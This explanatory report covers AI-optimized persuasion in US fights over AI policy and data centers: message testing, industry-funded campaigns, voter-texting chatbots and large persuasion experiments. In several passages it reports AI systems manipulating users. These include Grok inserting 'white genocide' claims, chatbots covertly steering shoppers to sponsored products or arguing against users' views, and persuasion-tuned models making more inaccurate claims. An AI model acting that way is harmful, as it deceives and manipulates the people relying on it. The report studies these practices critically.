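# Using AI-Optimized Persuasion on One's Own Public About AI Policy

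## What is AI-optimized persuasion?

AI-optimized persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to write, test, select or deliver messages so that they change opinions as much as possible. Campaigns polled voters and tested slogans long before chatbots existed, and advertisers have long run two versions of an ad to see which sells more. AI makes this work cheaper and faster. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can draft a hundred versions of an appeal in minutes, and other software can read the public's comments, score the drafts and match them to audiences. American political consultants have adopted these tools quickly. The American Association of Political Consultants' *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) found that 57% of the 213 members surveyed used AI daily for work, up from 34% a year earlier.

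Companies and many governments want public support for building data centers, power supply and chip capacity for AI. Other groups, and some politicians, want support for regulating AI or slowing the construction. The fights are often very local. In November 2026, voters in 10 US states faced 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and nearly all the results went against the data centers. Both sides now have good reason to use whatever tools work, which raises the question of whether a government should use them on its own citizens, or a company on its own users.

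Persuasion is not wrong in itself. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), an early survey of the subject, points out that democratic elections depend on it, as candidates openly debate, buy advertisements and try to win people over. The paper defines AI persuasion broadly, as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anybody intended it. A chatbot that gives a confident wrong answer can qualify. AI-optimized persuasion is narrower, because somebody chooses which opinion to change and measures how far it moves.

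### An invented county campaign

An invented example shows the steps. A county will vote on a data-center moratorium, a temporary halt to permits for large new data centers. (S&P Global (2026) reported a real 18-month moratorium in Montgomery County, Maryland, for sites that draw 25 megawatts or more.) A campaign wants to win the vote, and the method is the same whichever side it is on.

The campaign starts by gathering data on what people think and feel. It runs 50,000 comments that residents sent to the county through an emotion classifier, software that labels text, faces, voices or body signals with emotions such as fear or anger. These labels may not be reliable. Suppose the classifier finds a lot of fear about electric bills, and anger that officials negotiated with a developer in private.

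Governments already analyze public comments in bulk. According to *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), a report by Canada's industry department, ISED, the department used language models from four companies to sort more than 64,600 responses to a 2025 consultation on AI policy by question, theme and sentiment, and human reviewers checked the output. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, DSIT, has an internal tool, Consult, that extracts topics from consultation responses. Both departments wanted to learn what the public thought, but a campaign can use the same sorted comments to decide what to tell people. Campaigns can also study opinion without waiting for comments. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican strategists using one program that scans millions of social media sites a day for shifts in opinion, and another, Aaru,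 that builds pools of simulated voters for them to poll.

Next the campaign asks a language model for messages and keeps 20. Some appeal to the fear, some to the anger, and a few just list tax revenue and water use. Burtell and Woodside compare this to having a team of speechwriters and picking whichever speech looks most likely to move the audience. The drafts vary in quality. Higher Ground Labs, which funds technology for Democratic campaigns, had agencies make 15 ads with varying amounts of AI and tested them on 37,867 people in battleground states before the 2024 election. Its report, *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024), found that AI-assisted ads could match human-made ones, but not consistently. Uneven quality matters less than it used to, because drafts cost almost nothing to produce and the campaign discards the bad ones in the next step.

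That step is message testing, which means showing versions of a message to random groups and keeping the ones that shift answers most compared with a control group. The campaign recruits 10,500 people and randomly assigns them to 21 groups of 500. Twenty groups each read a different message, and the control group reads something unrelated, such as a text about library hours. Everyone then rates how strongly they favor the campaign's side, from 0 to 100. Tests like this are routine in American politics. Swayable, a company that sells them, wrote in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it had run tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025, and for many advocacy groups. Some campaigns now test messages without recruiting people. Axios reports that Aaru can also predict how voters will respond to an ad. This is faster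 and cheaper, but the results are only useful if Aaru's model of the voters is accurate.

The campaign then chooses the winning messages and delivers them. It can send everyone the best message, or it can work out which message did best among renters, retirees or people who wrote angry comments, and send each group its own. The second approach is called microtargeting, which means using data about a person to choose which message they see. How much this adds to one good message is an open question. The message might go out as a leaflet, a video or a chatbot conversation. After delivery, the campaign surveys people again, gives the language model the messages that worked as examples, and asks for 20 more. Each round costs little, so there is no obvious point at which to stop.

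### What the test measures

The 21st group is the control group, which takes the same survey at the same time but gets no persuasive message. The campaign needs it because opinions also change for other reasons. If the power fails across the county in the week of the test, everyone's score may drop, and a campaign that only compared people before and after would blame its message. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, and even traits nobody thought to ask about. A gap between a message group and the control group therefore comes from the message or from chance.

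That gap is the persuasion effect, the difference in average opinion between people who got a message and the control group. If the control group averages 50 and the readers of message 7 average 53, the effect is 3 points. Researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread, to compare studies that used different scales. In the county the standard deviation is 25 points, so a 3-point effect is 0.12 standard deviations.

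*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people used a custom chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the topic could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a bot that openly argued with them. That single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for the eight weeks of covert persuasion. On the county's scale, those effects would be 9 points and less than 1 point.

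Part of the difference arises because about 40% of the people with the covert chatbot never had a conversation in which basic income came up, but the average includes them. This is the right way to count for a campaign, which cannot make anyone listen. A survey that pays people to read a message doesn't capture this problem, so the county's test will probably overestimate the effect of all 20 messages.

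A shift on an opinion scale doesn't translate directly into votes. When Velez and colleagues recoded one of their questions as a yes-or-no ballot proposal, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert one by 1 point, with a margin of error that included zero. The number of votes that change depends on how many people are already close to switching sides. Changes in opinion may also not lead to changes in behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites research from other fields in which effects on attitudes and behavior did not correspond, although its own experiments found sizable effects of AI conversations on political behavior.

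### Why the winner looks better than it is

Even if all 20 of the county campaign's messages were equally good, their groups would score differently, because with only 500 people in each, some groups would happen to contain a few more enthusiasts than others. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size, which is 25 / √500, or about 1.12 points. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the middle. By luck alone, the top-scoring message would therefore look about 2 points better than the average one (1.87 × 1.12 ≈ 2.1), on average.

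The same calculation gives a lucky lead of about 0.6 points with two messages and 2.8 with 100. Because a language model makes drafts nearly free, a campaign can test many more of them, which inflates the winning score unless the campaign also pays for larger groups to match.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Its size depends on how much the messages' true effects differ. A 2024 article estimated that spread for political ads from a large archive of campaigns' own experiments. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives corrected standard deviations of 1.4 points for ads in 2018, 0.5 for races below the presidency in 2020 and 0.3 for the 2020 presidential race. Those ads promoted candidates, so they are only a rough guide to a vote on data centers. The table applies each figure to the county's test, assuming bell curves throughout. On average, the winner's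 real lead is its apparent lead multiplied by the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences.

| If the 20 messages differ as much as... | Spread of true effects (points) | Winner's apparent lead over the average message | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| identical messages | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 2020 presidential ads | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 2020 ads for lower offices | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
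| 2018 ads | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The apparent lead barely changes over the first three rows, so the campaign cannot tell from the winning score alone whether the winning message is slightly better or no better.

The top-scoring option is still the one to run. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) found that raw scores work well for choosing a winner but can mislead as forecasts of how it will perform. In its simulations, no single correction to the forecast was best in every case. The raw score did fine when the options differed a lot, while cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one part of the sample and scores it on another, did best when they were nearly alike.

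The county campaign's simplest remedy is to test the winning message again, against a new control group and with many more people. Two groups of 500 leave a margin of error of about 3 points either way on a persuasion effect. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 4,800 people in each group. The winner's first-round score is partly luck, so a consultant who quotes only that score is likely to overstate the message's effect, as is a critic who quotes it as proof of the tools' power.

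### Who speaks, to whom, by what method, for which policy

"Should they use this on the public?" runs four questions together, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different ones.

One is who speaks. The county government might pay for the 20 messages with tax money, or a developer that wants to build might, or a residents' association that wants the moratorium. Even if the messages are identical, the law treats these speakers differently, and residents have different reasons to trust each one.

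Cases also differ in their audience, which may be citizens, customers or users. A developer's television ad reaches people who have no obligation to the developer and can change the channel. A chatbot company trying to influence its own users already has their attention and often a long record of their questions.

People most often overlook differences in method. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) reports that Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study marketing and psychology, divide personalized AI persuasion into how the persuader gathers personal information, what kind of information it is, how the message uses it, and how the message is delivered. People tend to object to one of these and not the rest. Someone might accept testing 20 truthful leaflets on volunteers, but object to software that decides from a letter to the county that its writer is frightened,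 then uses that fear. Political consultants make similar distinctions. In the AAPC survey, 80% called it ethical to use AI to test and optimize ads, while 5% said the same of undisclosed, AI-made testimonials from voters who do not exist.

The last element is the policy. People easily forgive a method when it serves a cause they like. A quick test for this bias is to keep the speaker, audience and method fixed and switch the side. If the pro-moratorium campaign can fairly play on fear of electric bills, its opponents can fairly play on fear of losing jobs to the next county.

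### The speaker's own public

A government's own citizens elect it, fund it and, in the invented county, are about to instruct it on permits. If the county government runs the campaign, it is using their money to shape the instruction it will then follow. A company advertising to strangers or an advocacy group may want the result just as badly, but it doesn't have this problem because it doesn't work for the voters.

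With firms and their users, the issue is that people depend on chatbots for help and mostly cannot see why they got one answer rather than another. Velez and colleagues open their paper with the example of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which in May 2025 began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That was obvious, but subtler steering is harder to notice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two randomized studies with 2,012 participants in which chatbots steered shoppers toward sponsored products. Few participants noticed, and disclosure labels like those on shopping sites did not seem to be enough.

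The shopping result probably differs from the tiny effect of eight weeks of covert political argument because shoppers come to choose a product, so every conversation offers a chance to persuade them, while most people seldom raise basic income with a chatbot. If so, a firm has the most influence over users who bring up the subject themselves, such as a county resident who asks a chatbot whether data centers raise electric bills. The company behind the answer may have a stake in the vote.

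## Who is trying to change the public's mind about AI, and how?

AI companies and their investors have paid for campaigns on both sides of the argument over AI policy. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that they gave over $180 million ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs (US political committees that can spend without limit on elections but must name their donors) and dark-money groups (nonprofits that can spend on political causes without naming theirs). The two biggest networks wanted different laws and spent millions against each other, although Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on money in politics, treats all of the money as part of a single influence operation.

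### Two networks and one expensive primary

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It favors light regulation and a national AI rulebook that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists its main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, appeared some months later to oppose it. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions more to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections, which would still leave the nonprofit free to advertise about AI policy.

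Both sides promote their policies partly by appealing to fear. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) describes the funders of pro-industry groups warning that the US could lose the AI race to China, and safety groups warning of harm to jobs, children and the environment.

The networks spent most heavily on candidates. Their biggest fight of the cycle was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First, which wanted regulation, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is a poor guide to what voters thought of regulation.

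After that the super PACs became cautious. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two of Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans either network supported lost, which suggests that their party hurt them more than their position on AI did.

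### Selling data centers

Build American AI is the dark-money arm of Leading the Future. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported its launch that October and its plan to run ads on the industry's legislative goals. By August 31, 2026, the group had about $50 million in cash and was launching a campaign about data centers, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. The campaign, which the group described only as costing millions, would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin with paid ads, local organizing, research and press work. Its message was that the US should build what it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment.

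The choice of states makes sense. Candidates for governor of Kansas in both parties had been arguing about a moratorium, and data centers had become an issue in Ohio's close Senate race. In Wisconsin, OpenAI plans a $15 billion site at Port Washington (Moore, 2026, *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*). Brockman, OpenAI's president, is therefore helping to pay for a campaign in a state where OpenAI wants to build.

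The group's public statements were less conciliatory than its official message. *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes its representative telling Bloomberg that "the loudest and most extreme voices" should not dictate America's future. But an August survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center had just found that a majority of US adults, 61%, opposed new data centers near them.

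Build American AI also claims more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found in Google and Meta's advertising data that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads to collect sign-ups, or a little over a dollar per name. Buying ads to find sympathizers is ordinary, and the people on the list did sign up. But the number mainly reflects how much the group spent on ads, and a legislator who hears "grassroots" probably won't picture a list built that way.

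The Data Center Coalition, the industry's largest trade association, has worked at this for longer. Since 2024 it has set up advocacy groups in eight states under the name America Connects. The groups have names like Virginia Connects and Connected Georgia, which don't show that a trade association is paying. Moore reports nearly 54 million YouTube views for their ads in Virginia, Texas, Pennsylvania, Georgia and North Carolina. The ads promise good jobs, among other things. Views don't measure how many people changed their minds, and one person can account for dozens of them.

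Local opponents are harder to audit because federal filings don't cover local ballot measures. The national totals therefore leave out what residents' groups spent on those measures and what developers spent in response. The opponents' visible methods are mostly old ones, such as the demonstration at Utah's capitol on May 23, 2026 that appears in Bond and McDaniel's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Their job has also been easier, because most of what they say matches what their audience already thinks.

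### Influencers, paid links and fake accounts

In May 2026 WIRED reported on the use of social media influencers by Build American AI, a pro-industry group. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release by critics of the industry, summarizes WIRED's findings that vendors courted "left-of-center" influencers on TikTok and Instagram and that the resulting ads did not disclose who was behind them.

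A longer investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, followed in November. It concerns Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers to post links. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, noticed that many shortened links on X passed through the same intermediate address before reaching an article. The address included a code for the influencer and the campaign, and many of the destination pages had tags that named Urban Legend as the source of the click. Dowdell used this information to find at least two dozen AI-related campaigns and over 80 influencers who had "likely" taken money for their posts. Most of the posts showed no sign of sponsorship.

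The links tie the posts to Urban Legend quite firmly, but the evidence that the firm paid for them is weaker. Payment is a reasonable inference, since an archived copy of the firm's terms promises influencers a fee for each click, sign-up or donation. Urban Legend's clients are mostly unknown. One post carried an ad label and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group with links to David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser. Urban Legend declined to comment.

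The most common themes were attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" and support for the administration's policy on chip sales to China. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety line, so anyone who pays can use the method. Groups that criticize the industry did much of this research, and a similar search of safety groups' influencer deals might find more examples on that side.

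Paying influencers per click also partly replaces message testing, without any AI. An influencer who earns more from one wording than another will soon learn which to use. But the influencer is learning how to get clicks, and a post can draw many clicks without persuading anyone.

A network of more than 400 apparently fake accounts has taken Nvidia's side since November 2025, mostly by opposing limits on its chip sales to China. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes accounts that posed as day traders, a data scientist and a nurse's aide. They posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and dozens replied to one prominent advocate of export controls. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had failed to find their source. The network also promotes one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests that its operator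 has several clients, but nothing published shows that Nvidia was one of them.

### What governments have said

The White House presents AI as a race. *America's AI Action Plan*, from the first year of Trump's second term, promises that winning "global dominance" in AI will bring prosperity and security, and it makes infrastructure one of its three pillars. In a post quoted by TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*, Trump wrote that a community would refuse data centers only if it wanted to end up "backwards and poor," and that accepting them would bring jobs and far lower taxes. TechRadar's reporter pointed out that several states have lost billions in revenue to tax exemptions for data centers.

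Governors have split over data centers. Colorado's Jared Polis, a Democrat, has been enthusiastic about them. Texas's Greg Abbott, a Republican who once supported them, has told companies to pay for their own infrastructure and paused new grid approvals pending an audit. Build American AI now holds up both states as models, which shows how quickly its message has moved toward critics' complaints about cost.

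Contracts and budgets would show whether an agency also bought ads or tested its wording on the public, which a post or a policy plan can't. But an administration may not need to spend public money if its allies will spend theirs. TechRadar reports that the Republican Party asked AI firms for help with the backlash because it feared the backlash could lose it Ohio's Senate seat. Innovation Council Action could serve the same purpose, but Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of direct spending on federal elections so far and little activity beyond YouTube and social media. If officials leave persuasion to groups like these, taxpayers don't pay for it, but they also have no budget records showing what was done.

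### Chatbots that text voters

The clearest documented use of AI on voters is the text-message chatbot. A person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when somebody replies (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). The campaign gives the AI the candidate's positions and approved answers beforehand. One vendor, Convos, worked on 10 campaigns in 2025. By July 2026 it had about 50 and was aiming for 100.

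Its best-known job was Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, which had nothing to do with AI policy. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. The message introduced its sender as a virtual assistant, so voters could tell they were not writing to a volunteer.

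Taylor won easily, and the texts probably had little to do with it. If those 10,000 conversations had each been as persuasive as the open debate about basic income in Velez and colleagues' experiment, which shifted a yes-or-no vote by 21 points, they would have moved about 2,100 votes, or 0.19 points across everyone who got a text. That could decide a close county referendum but could not close a 20-point gap. People who answer a stranger's text may also be easier or harder to persuade than paid volunteers.

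The conversations also give campaigns information about the people they contact. Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, told Deseret News (2026) that the company can show a campaign which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most. Another company, aKillion, says its system adds each exchange to the individual's voter file so that a campaign can sort people by what they wrote, according to CMOtech. A resident who texts back to ask about water use may not realize that the campaign can also use the question to plan its next mailing.

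Opponents of data centers also use these tools. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia, drafted a proposal to block data centers that local people don't want and described himself as "personally pretty against AI." But his campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, which he told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) was probably its most complicated decision. His reason, which opponents of regulation could also give, was that the conversations made people feel heard.

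Josh Justice, who runs an older texting company, disagrees. He told Javaid that using generative AI to talk to voters is unethical, and that a disclaimer helps but defeats the purpose. He has a commercial interest in this view, as chatbot vendors do in the opposite one.

### Writing for chatbots to read

Campaigns also tailor their messages to chatbots. The head of the National Conference on Citizenship, a US nonprofit, says about 25% of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate while deciding how to vote, according to *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post from October 2026. Consultants now sell "generative engine optimization," which means arranging online material so that chatbots repeat it.

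Reuters saw a pitch that the firm Visigent prepared for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The firm proposed to publish hundreds of policy pages designed for AI, buy placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and post on Reddit and YouTube. It would then track the chatbots' answers to political questions and keep changing the content until those answers matched the candidate's platform. This is message testing with a chatbot instead of volunteers, and it is cheaper because a chatbot can answer the same question a thousand times. The pitch doesn't show that Minogue's campaign bought the service or that it would have worked.

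A candidate for the board of Denver's regional transit district tried a more innocent version. According to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), he found that chatbots did not seem to have any information about the election. He got profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia so that the election would be listed. This gave the chatbots accurate information about every candidate, whereas the Massachusetts pitch was designed to get chatbots to recommend one candidate.

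Both examples concern candidates, but the technique would suit a data-center campaign just as well. It may also explain part of the appeal of websites that few people read, since chatbots might still cite them. Model Republic found that Lyceum, a site launched in June 2026, had carried unsigned policy editorials linked to Urban Legend campaigns, and it rated the same account's other editorials as largely AI-generated. Nobody has shown that chatbots cited Lyceum.

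### Emotion classifiers: no documented case

The published accounts of these campaigns describe chatbots, AI-written articles, influencers and paid ads, but not anyone using an emotion classifier to promote data centers or regulation.

This is only weak evidence that nobody does. A partner at Vector Political, another texting firm, told Javaid that clients are reluctant to go public about their AI tools. Dark-money groups don't have to itemize what they buy. Even super PACs can be opaque. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint to the Federal Election Commission alleging that Leading the Future's two party-aligned arms hid their real spending behind shell companies.

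The texting chatbots come close. Convos reports voters' frustrations to its clients, and a campaign with the conversations on file could get a list of the angriest people and what they were angry about with one more instruction to a language model. Outsiders would have no way to know it had done so.

### The votes of November 3, 2026

Voters went against data centers in 40 of the 41 local measures on the ballot, Stan reports. The results alone don't show that the industry's ads failed or that the opponents' campaigns were highly effective.

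Opinion had turned before most of the ads arrived. Gallup found 70% of Americans against data centers in their area, and Moore cites a poll that put the figure at three-quarters. Annenberg found 61% opposed in August, a record and up from March. The numbers differ partly because pollsters ask different questions, but all show a clear majority against. The places that voted were also not typical, since measures to restrict data centers tend to reach the ballot where people are already upset about a data center.

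There was also no control group for the votes, so they are weak evidence of whether either side's campaigning changed minds. Opposition rose during 2026 while the industry was advertising, but it might have risen faster without the ads. Build American AI's new campaign began in three states and the measures were spread over 10, so at least seven of those states were outside its first wave. The effect of the opponents' leaflets and meetings is also unclear, because a town that votes 70% against a data center may have been 70% opposed before the campaigning began.

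With 40 similar counties voting, an advertiser could have tested whether its ads had an effect by picking 20 at random, running the ads only there, and comparing the results. But with so few counties and so many local grievances, only a large effect would have been detectable.

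## How far can AI move opinion on policy?

The November ballot measures had no control group, but several large experiments on AI persuasion did. These experiments broadly agree that one conversation with a chatbot that openly argues for a policy can move opinion by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. The effect on an electorate depends on how many people have such a conversation, and the best field evidence so far suggests that few do.

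### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models. Each model was told to persuade the person of a set position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

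Conversations persuaded people more than written messages did. A 200-word text by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, while talking to the same model moved people about 9. The invented county campaign used 20 written messages, the weaker format.

Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. The effect rose about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. On that trend, a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the best models of early 2025 would add about 3 points to a baseline of 10.6. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

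The researchers then tried post-training aimed at persuasion. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier round made no measurable difference. A reward model worked better. This second model, trained on about 56,000 conversations, predicted how far each possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score, in effect testing messages within a single conversation with software instead of volunteers. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of open-source models, but only about 0.6 points to that of commercial ones.

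In the paper's preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the method took one small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Models of this size can run on a laptop, so a residents' association could use one as easily as a developer could, and no AI company could refuse either of them.

Researchers don't yet agree on which kind of training makes a model more persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 people read texts on ten political issues. Training a small model on persuasive arguments raised its effect by 0.30 standard deviations, and then teaching it to prefer the stronger of two arguments added nothing. This is roughly the reverse of the *Science* result. Participants in the 2026 study read texts instead of conversing with a model, so both findings could be right.

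The easiest improvement was a better instruction. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from political psychology, such as recasting a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model data about the person added less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the best model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start.

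### Many facts, some of them wrong

Hackenburg and colleagues think that factual claims account for most of the persuasion. They found that instructions that produced more checkable claims per conversation also produced more persuasion, at about 0.3 points per extra claim. With the factual instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. If the relationship is causal, 15 extra claims would add about 4.5 points. But the experimenters never varied the number of claims on its own, and an instruction to use facts probably changes a conversation in other ways.

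Contests between AI and skilled people give better evidence on quantity. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others across 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts picked their own issues, researched them in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the margin at about 5 points. The experts still lost after practicing against the same AI. They matched the AI only when it had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length.

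People given a couple of dozen claims in nine minutes can't check them, so it matters how many are true. An AI fact-checker with web access rated 466,769 claims from the *Science* study and found 81% more accurate than not. Its scores closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. The more persuasive setups were less accurate. The factual instruction lowered the accurate share of the newer GPT-4o's claims from 78% to 62%. The change in post-training that made GPT-4o more persuasive also cut its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points.

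The setups designed for maximum persuasion made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average setup made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The first group therefore made nearly seven false or doubtful claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average setup.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without reducing persuasion. The false claims probably appear because a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of good ones. A campaign that checked its chatbot's claims and dropped the false ones might therefore lose very little persuasiveness.

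How far AI can move opinion on policy would depend on whether the campaign has a good case. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. The chatbots could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling them to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting the theories. An accuracy rule most weakens campaigns that rely on falsehoods, which could include a developer's promise that electric bills won't rise or an opponent's claim that the wells will run dry.

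### Candidates are harder to sell than ballot measures

Hause Lin and colleagues published a study of voters in *Nature* on the same day as the *Science* paper. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal. Support for the favored candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The chatbot was more persuasive when it talked about policy than about personality, and with people who had opposed its candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris.

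Similar experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland found larger effects. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports shifts of 10 points or more among opposition voters in many cases. The largest shift, roughly 10 to 14 points according to Smithsonian Magazine, came in Massachusetts, where Scientific American says 500 people talked to chatbots about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. That estimate is rough because the sample was small.

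The gap between Trump and psychedelics makes sense because by late 2024 most Americans had spent years forming an opinion of Trump, while few had thought much about legal psilocybin. AI policy includes both kinds of question. Whether federal law should override state AI rules is obscure enough that a chatbot might shift many people's views. It would probably shift fewer people on a data center planned nearby, since most already oppose having one near them and those who live closest have usually heard the arguments.

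The *Nature* study also found that, across countries and models, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although all were told to stick to facts. Nature Asia notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Some may have reported a change of mind out of politeness, although part of the effect remained a month later.

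### Chatbots against campaign ads

The *Science* study did not compare its chatbots with campaign ads, and the *Nature* study compared its results with ad effects from earlier experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested chatbots and an ad in the same experiment. In August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, and others talked to a chatbot that made the same case. The video raised the share in favor by 13.5 points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. The team planned the same comparison for a $15 minimum wage, but a fault left the video page blank, so they used an estimate of the ad's effect from an earlier study. Adjusted for the different sample, that estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6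 for the chatbots.

Some of the chatbots' lead over the ad may come from having more time with participants. A typical conversation ran to seven turns, with the chatbot writing about 600 words to the participant's 68, while the ad didn't get several minutes of anyone's attention. These effects also look bigger than those Hackenburg and colleagues found, partly because they are measured by how many people crossed into support, not by points on a scale.

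In November 2025 the team tested the newest models at the time on 6,157 people. The models always argued against the participant's view. Only one conversation, with Claude, ended with the chatbot discussing both sides instead of trying to persuade.

| Model | Average effect (points) | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
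| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

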